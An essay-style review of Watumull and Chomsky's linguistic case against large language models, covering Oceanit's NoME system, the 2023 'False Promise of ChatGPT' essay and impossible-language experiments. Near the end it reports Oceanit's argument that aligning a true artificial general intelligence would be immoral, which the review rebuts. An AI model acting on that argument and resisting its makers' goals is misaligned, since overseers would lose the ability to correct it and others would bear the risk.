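Watumull and Chomsky cite an experiment by Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, and his student Daniel Bobrow as evidence that aliens would find the same system. The two ran thousands of the simplest possible Turing machines. Many halted at once, erased their input or looped forever. All the others did effectively the same thing, which was to count.

Minsky concluded that anyone who searches through simple processes will soon find arithmetic, long before any more complicated process that resembles it. Watumull and Chomsky add that counting is a form of Merge, applied repeatedly to a single item. They infer that evolution, as another search through possible processes, would soon find something like Merge on any planet.

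They also explain why it would find Merge and not a similar system. There are only a few very short sets of rules, so there can't be one for every slightly different result. If you took the number 7 out of arithmetic, for example, the same simple rules wouldn't generate what is left. They compare systems like arithmetic and Merge to islands with nothing close by.

The argument's weak step is the one from counting to language. Counting requires Merge to work on only one item at a time, while building a sentence requires it to combine different items, and a creature could have the first ability without the second. Minsky himself called the experiment a "tiny fragment of evidence" about what the universe of possible computations looks like. Evolution also works by modifying existing animals, not by trying out programs in order of length, and a change usually has to be useful to spread.

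Watumull and Chomsky also quote the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who says that whatever is possible has usually evolved more than once. Eyes have evolved separately on Earth more than forty times, according to Universe Today, but on Watumull and Chomsky's own view recursive syntax has evolved only once, in humans. They suggest that it came from a small rewiring of the brain, quite recently and suddenly. If they are right, Merge looks more like a lucky accident than something evolution was bound to find.

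Near the end, Watumull and Chomsky limit their own argument. A universal Turing machine can run any program, and if a theory is a kind of program, a mind like that could in principle understand everything. But a machine that generated every possible explanation, true and false, would be no help, because picking out the true ones is as hard as thinking of them. A useful mind has to restrict the guesses it considers, and they think these restrictions "may very well be uniquely human". If so, an alien could share Merge with us and still find our theories very strange. This is much closer to Munévar's position than the rest of the chapter is.

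### Anthronoetic AI

Watumull and Chomsky expect the same convergence in machines. They think any AI with human-level intelligence would have to be recursive, and on this basis they divide AI into two kinds. "Weak" AI is machine learning, including the neural networks behind most current systems. They call it brute force, trained to link patterns in its input and produce outputs that approximate the data, by a process unlike human thought. They write that such systems "will never be genuinely intelligent". "Strong" AI, which they also call anthronoetic, would reach human-level ability by thinking in a human style, with a grammar that generates structures and a flexible grasp of meaning. They credit Alan Turing with the idea and say that programs of this kind, based on generative grammars, "are finally being built", citing only a page on Oceanit's website.

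The argument about convergence doesn't support this division, and may count against it. If simple searches tend to find Merge, then training a neural network, which is also a search, might find it too. Watumull and Chomsky include "modern computers" among the things that could unconsciously search the space of possible programs. They may be right that an intelligent machine needs recursion, but that doesn't mean engineers have to build it in by hand.

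Oceanit's own anthronoetic system is the Noetic Mathematical Engine, or NoME, which sounds like "Noam" as a tribute to Chomsky. Oceanit's *Noetic Mathematical Engine*, an undated page, says that NoME combines Chomskyan linguistic theory with "analogy algorithms" and explains to users how it reached each answer. Oceanit hasn't published the algorithms or described how they work with Merge. The company also says that machine learning cannot, even in principle, solve some of the deepest problems in science and society, but it doesn't name any.

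The page proposes a wide range of uses:

- predicting and explaining how RNA folds, for work on cancer treatments and other therapies
- detecting malware, neutralising ransomware and predicting cyberattacks
- assisting people with scientific research and war games
- interpreting signals from a new brain sensor

It is reasonable to try a grammar-based system on RNA because a strand of RNA folds back and pairs with itself, and the pairs are often nested, like the shapes a1 a2 b2 b1 in the baboon experiment. Rules for nested structure can therefore describe many of the folds. But they don't determine which of the possible folds a given molecule will take, which a useful prediction has to get right.

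Oceanit made larger claims in a September 2024 blog post, *Creating Tony Stark's JARVIS in the real world*, whose title refers to the computer assistant in the *Iron Man* films. According to the post, NoME is already in use in collaboration with the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research. Oceanit says that NoME is helping researchers to understand cancer and physicists to develop theories of dark matter, and that it has played a "pivotal role" against COVID-19. The post doesn't name a paper, a researcher outside the company or a specific finding. Oceanit acknowledges that systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can hold conversations and answer complex questions, but says NoME's advantage is "true understanding", which is much harder to test than those abilities.

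No measured result for NoME is public. Oceanit's pages on the system contain no test scores or comparisons with other systems, and there is no known account of the DARPA or Navy work from outside the company. Patent filings and federal contract records might show more about what the company has built. On the undated page, Oceanit describes NoME as in development and "hopes" to replicate human thought with it, which is hard to reconcile with the blog post's account of what the system already does.

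Two of the proposed uses would be easy to test. Researchers could compare NoME's predicted RNA folds with structures already determined in laboratories, and they could run its malware detector on files already known to be harmful or safe. NoME's explanations would need a separate test, because a program can produce a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers could, for example, change a fact used in the explanation and see whether the answer changes too.

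## The ChatGPT essay and later statements on AI, 2023 to 2026

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* on March 8, 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They contrasted universal grammar with large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They accepted that LLMs can help with programming and a few other narrow tasks, but said that LLMs have "ineradicable defects" and that machine learning of this kind cannot lead to real understanding.

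Reporters treated the essay as mostly Chomsky's. *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are 'marvels of machine learning'* (Bove, 2023) named all three authors once and then attributed most quotations to Chomsky alone. Oceanit (2023) credited the three equally. The only passage in the essay attributed to one author is a conversation about Mars that Watumull had with ChatGPT.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied within two days. Downes (2023) reports in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that Aaronson compared people who think LLMs are a laughable fad to people who said the same of the World Wide Web in 1993. In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the essay and pointed out that one of its harshest critics, the linguist Emily Bender, also thinks LLMs are a poor model of language. Aaronson was right about how much people would use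 LLMs, but that doesn't settle the essay's specific claims, several of which researchers can test.

### Explanation and prediction

The authors illustrate their main argument with a falling apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that this one would not have fallen without gravity. They say machine learning can only describe and predict because it posits no causes or laws, so its predictions "will always be superficial and dubious".

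In support, they cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that scientists look for powerful and improbable theories, not highly probable ones. Einstein's idea that mass bends space-time seems far less probable than Aristotle's idea that apples fall because the earth is their natural place, but Einstein's idea explains why they fall. The authors conclude that a program that relies on probabilities will miss the insightful answer.

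This argument conflates the probability that a theory is true, which Popper was writing about, with the probability that a word comes next, which an LLM estimates. After "According to Einstein, apples fall because mass bends", the most probable continuation is "space-time", however improbable the theory is. The essay also objects that a program can learn that the earth is flat as well as that it is round, but people have believed both.

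In *Chomsky on ChatGPT*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, a reader objects that anyone who has spent time with ChatGPT knows it can give causal explanations. That is weak evidence, since the program could be repeating explanations from its training text. New mathematical problems are a better test. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. The models had to write full proofs for new problems, so they couldn't repeat answers from their training text. A correct proof is neither superficial nor dubious, so the word "always" was wrong. But a proof is not a causal theory of the physical world, and these results don't show that the models think as people do.

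Chomsky had already offered a defence in a 2012 interview, quoted in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024). He imagined replacing a physics department with a computer that analyses endless videos of what happens outside the window. The computer would predict the next scene better than any physicist, he said, but nobody would gain the kind of understanding that science aims at.

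Piantadosi answers that fitting a statistical model is often a way of building and comparing theories. The settings that make the data most probable also give the data the shortest description. This is awkward for Watumull and Chomsky, who in 2020 had made compression their test of an explanation. By that test, a network that predicts text well has explained something about it. But a fair measure of the description's length would have to include the network itself, which can run to many billions of numbers, while linguists who write a grammar hope to fit it on a few pages.

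Two other critics, Rawski and Baumont, objected to Piantadosi's logic. A program that worked as people do would behave as people do, but behaving that way doesn't prove that it works as they do. Similarly, someone who is wet may have been swimming or may just have had a shower. Piantadosi agrees that the inference isn't deductively valid but replies that hardly any inference in science is. Researchers make progress by looking for cases where two mechanisms would give different results, and the essay offers one such case.

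### Possible and impossible languages

The essay claimed, without citing an experiment, that programs like ChatGPT, unlike people, "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If that were true, an LLM's success with English would not help explain why human languages are the way they are.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, ran one. They took a collection of English text and altered every sentence by rule to make artificial languages of three types:

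- shuffles, which put the words in a new order, either at random or by a fixed rule
- reversals, which turn round all or part of the sentence
- "hops", which take a marker showing whether the verb is singular or plural and move it from just after the verb to four words further on

They trained five copies of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, on each language. They then measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options.

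Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training and random shuffles had the highest, so the models didn't learn all languages equally well. But reversed sentences came much closer to English than the shuffles did, and for the hops the differences were, in the authors' words, "quite minimal". In a finer test, GPT-2 predicted the verb marker best in its natural place, but it also learned to expect the marker four words later.

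The hops matter most for this dispute because Chomsky's school holds that the rules of human grammar depend on phrases and never count words. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objected that the experiment lacks a necessary comparison. The "natural" version puts the marker right after the verb, which is also a fixed distance, so a learner could master it without noticing any phrases.

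Later experiments with GPT-2 in other languages gave conflicting results. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve languages against shuffled and reversed versions of themselves. The real language had the lower perplexity at every stage of training, except that Italian did no better than a version with each pair of neighbouring words swapped. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language did better in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. When the first and third words of every sentence were swapped, GPT-2 did no better on the real language in seven of the nine cases.

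Ziv and colleagues split text into units differently and used different training settings, and they admit that such choices could reverse the pattern. They add that a sound measure of learning shouldn't depend so heavily on these choices. That is true, but it weakens their own result as much as it weakens the earlier ones.

Both teams agree that GPT-2 doesn't completely separate human languages from impossible ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it had more difficulty with ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic than with English whose words were shuffled in groups of three.

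Two papers from 2026 add to the case against "equal facility". In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, GPT-2 small ended with an error score of 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a language with an artificial rule for negation and 1.81 on reversed sentences. The gaps are large, but each figure comes from a single training run. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* describes another recent study, in which models eventually did about as well on altered languages as on natural ones but took longer to learn them. It also proposes that much of the pattern arises because the hardest languages for LLMs are those that disturb the relations between nearby words. Shuffling a whole sentence separates words that help to predict each other, while swapping two words near the start leaves most of the sentence intact.

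Kallini and colleagues had already suggested that LLMs and people share a preference for keeping related words close together. So the essay's claim that these programs have no preference among languages was wrong, at least for GPT-2. But preferring short distances between related words is different from preferring phrases, and these experiments don't show that GPT-2 has anything like universal grammar.

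*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) goes further and argues that LLMs cannot be models of human learning if they easily learn even some impossible languages. Two of Kallini's co-authors reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that people can easily learn some impossible languages too. In a 2003 experiment, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

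Defenders of universal grammar cite the same experiment, because brain scans showed different activity for the possible and impossible rules. Perhaps the subjects solved the impossible rules as puzzles, without using their capacity for language. If so, an "impossible" language is one that people can't learn in the normal way, and a network's perplexity can't show whether it learned that way. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, point out that nobody has a measure of how impossible a language is, and consider strong claims on either side premature. Results from a small model released in 2019 are also a poor guide to what current LLMs would do.

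### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

The authors use "John is too stubborn to talk to" as a test of grammar. The sentence means that John is too stubborn for other people to talk to him, whereas in "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would do the talking. The authors warn that a program "may well" misread the shorter sentence by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate". "John ate" means that John ate something or other, so the program might conclude that John won't talk to someone or other.

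A MetaFilter user asked ChatGPT within hours what the sentence means and reported the answer in the discussion *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT answered that John's stubbornness makes it difficult or impossible to communicate with him, which is the correct reading. This was only one query, and the training text may well have included an explanation of the sentence, because linguists have discussed it since the 1980s.

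Two months later, Haider (2023), in *Is Chat-GPT a grammatically competent informant?*, gave ChatGPT a wider set of grammar tasks in English and German. ChatGPT passed them "in style", including tests of restrictions on where question words can move, and it handled ambiguity surprisingly well but not perfectly. The charge of "linguistic incompetence" was therefore already hard to defend in the spring of 2023.

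There is some evidence, however, that a program can succeed at a task without doing it as people do. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports an experiment with sentences that people find hard to understand and simpler versions of the same sentences. Many LLMs did worse on the hard ones, as people did, but the strongest models did well on both. People might also stop making mistakes if they had more time and a pencil, though.

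### Learning from little data

The essay's claim that children acquire a grammar "from minuscule data" is better supported. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that LLMs receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child. LuCiD's *New Research Shows Why Toddlers Still Beat AI at Learning Language*, a research centre's summary of work led by the psychologist Caroline Rowland, reports that people would need 92,000 years to learn language at ChatGPT's pace. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, made this difference their first point against Piantadosi. It was still unexplained in August 2026, judging by the title of a Situational Intelligence article from that month, "Kids outlearn AI—and we still don't know why".

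The gap shows that children and LLMs learn very differently, but not that children have an inborn grammar. Frank lists other possible reasons for it: children already have concepts when they start to learn words, they see and touch what people talk about, and they learn in conversation with people who respond to them. An LLM that learns from text alone has none of these advantages.

One way to find out is to train models on as much language as a child hears. Yang and colleagues did this for their twelve languages. They used about ten million words of English, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, and matching text in the other languages. Their models could distinguish most real languages from altered ones, but that is far from a young child's fluency.

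The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to build the best model from a limited amount of text, has the same aim. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), entrants have improved their models by borrowing from the way children learn and by recombining the data, but have struggled to add vision efficiently. If a model with no built-in grammar became as fluent as a child from the data a child gets, the argument that children must have a universal grammar because their data is scarce would fail. No model appears to have done this yet.

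### The conversation about Mars

The essay's last argument is that an intelligent mind limits its own creativity by ethical principles, and that chatbots can't balance the two. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had too few limits, and in 2016 it posted large amounts of racist and misogynistic content after users fed it offensive material. ChatGPT has too many, according to the essay, because its programmers stopped it from contributing anything new to controversial discussions.

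The essay's evidence is Watumull's conversation with ChatGPT. He asked whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, or make it habitable for humans. ChatGPT summarised the arguments on both sides and said the answer depends on one's perspective. When Watumull asked for its own perspective, it replied that as an AI it had none. He asked why, and it said it had no experiences or feelings. He then asked whether people may morally seek help with moral decisions from an amoral AI, and it again gave both sides. Finally, he asked whether ChatGPT's moral indifference was itself immoral. It answered that it could be neither moral nor immoral, and that the people who design, train and use AI are responsible for keeping it in line with their principles.

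The authors saw in these answers "something like the banality of evil", the philosopher Hannah Arendt's phrase for the thoughtlessness of officials who carry out atrocities. They called ChatGPT's last answer a "just following orders" defence.

The comparison doesn't work. An official who follows orders is guilty because he could have understood what he was doing and refused. If ChatGPT is incapable of moral thought, as "The False Promise of ChatGPT" argues, its makers and users are the ones responsible, so its answer was correct.

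The conversation also can't show why ChatGPT stayed neutral. Watumull and his co-authors say that its programmers restricted it, so its refusal to take sides may reflect a company's decision about one product rather than a limit of machine learning. Watumull could have tested this by putting the same questions to a model without those restrictions.

### Oceanit on AI safety and alignment

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety. Oceanit responded with a statement endorsing the Future of Life Institute's view that LLMs are dangerous. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI. The statement is undated but refers to the 2024 elections as still to come. One sentence uses "I", but Oceanit doesn't identify the writer.

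Oceanit bases its argument on the essay's view of language. It says that general intelligence depends on linguistic competence and that LLMs are by design "now and forever linguistically incompetent". It concludes that they are "disastrously stupid" and that connecting them to weapons could lead to immense suffering or even extinction.

The warning about weapons is more convincing than the argument for it. A system can fully understand its orders and still mistake a school bus for a tank, and one with excellent language skills might be more dangerous in the wrong hands. Oceanit also doesn't object to all military uses of AI, since it has proposed its own system, NoME, for war games. It says that LLMs have only negative uses, such as disinformation and plagiarism, whereas Watumull and his co-authors had accepted that LLMs help with programming. Oceanit is promoting a rival kind of AI, and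 presents building it as the best answer to the danger.

Its most unusual claim is that it would be immoral to align a true artificial general intelligence, meaning to make it pursue the goals that people intend. Oceanit says an ordinary AI is better the more fully it achieves the objective someone gave it, while a true artificial general intelligence would create its own. It might choose not to play chess at all, for instance, instead of trying to be the best player. Oceanit argues that aligning such a mind would be wrong for the same reason that people shouldn't coerce children to align with them. It calls that "the definition of totalitarianism" and argues that moral progress would end if children were unable to think certain thoughts.

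But a child is born with human needs and feelings, and parents influence a character that is already forming. An AI has no goals until its makers design and train it, so they can't avoid shaping it. Leaving its goals to chance would put everyone else at risk. Parents also stop children from hurting people, which isn't totalitarian and doesn't limit what children can think. People have a stronger reason to prevent harm from a machine that could do far more damage than a child.

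Watumull's own work provides another reply. The essay describes moral thinking as constraining "the otherwise limitless creativity of our minds" with ethical principles. He and Chomsky argued in their 2020 chapter that a useful mind has to restrict the guesses it considers. Universal grammar is also supposed to be a limit that nobody chose and that makes learning a language possible. If built-in limits are good for human minds, they can't be wrong for artificial ones just because they rule out some thoughts.

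Oceanit's analogy would be more persuasive if an AI had interests of its own, because forcing it to serve people might then wrong it. But the ability to choose goals doesn't show that a system can be harmed, and Oceanit offers no other argument that it can.

### The Kant statement

In a passage Oceanit published for Immanuel Kant's 300th birthday in April 2024, Watumull and Chomsky write that people never deal with the material world directly, because their sense organs encode "theories" of physics and their cognitive organs encode "theories" of language. Following Popper, they hold that people gain knowledge by starting with conjectures and using data to correct or reject them, rather than by induction from data.

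The passage helps to explain why its authors dismiss LLMs, though it doesn't mention them. If nobody can gain knowledge just by generalising from data, a program that does nothing else has no knowledge. Yet LLMs also learn by correcting errors. During training, a model predicts the next word, compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts its settings to reduce the error. As Piantadosi points out, those settings can come to encode the structure of what produced the text. Watumull and Chomsky could still reply that a child's first conjectures are specifically about grammar, while a network's could be about almost anything.
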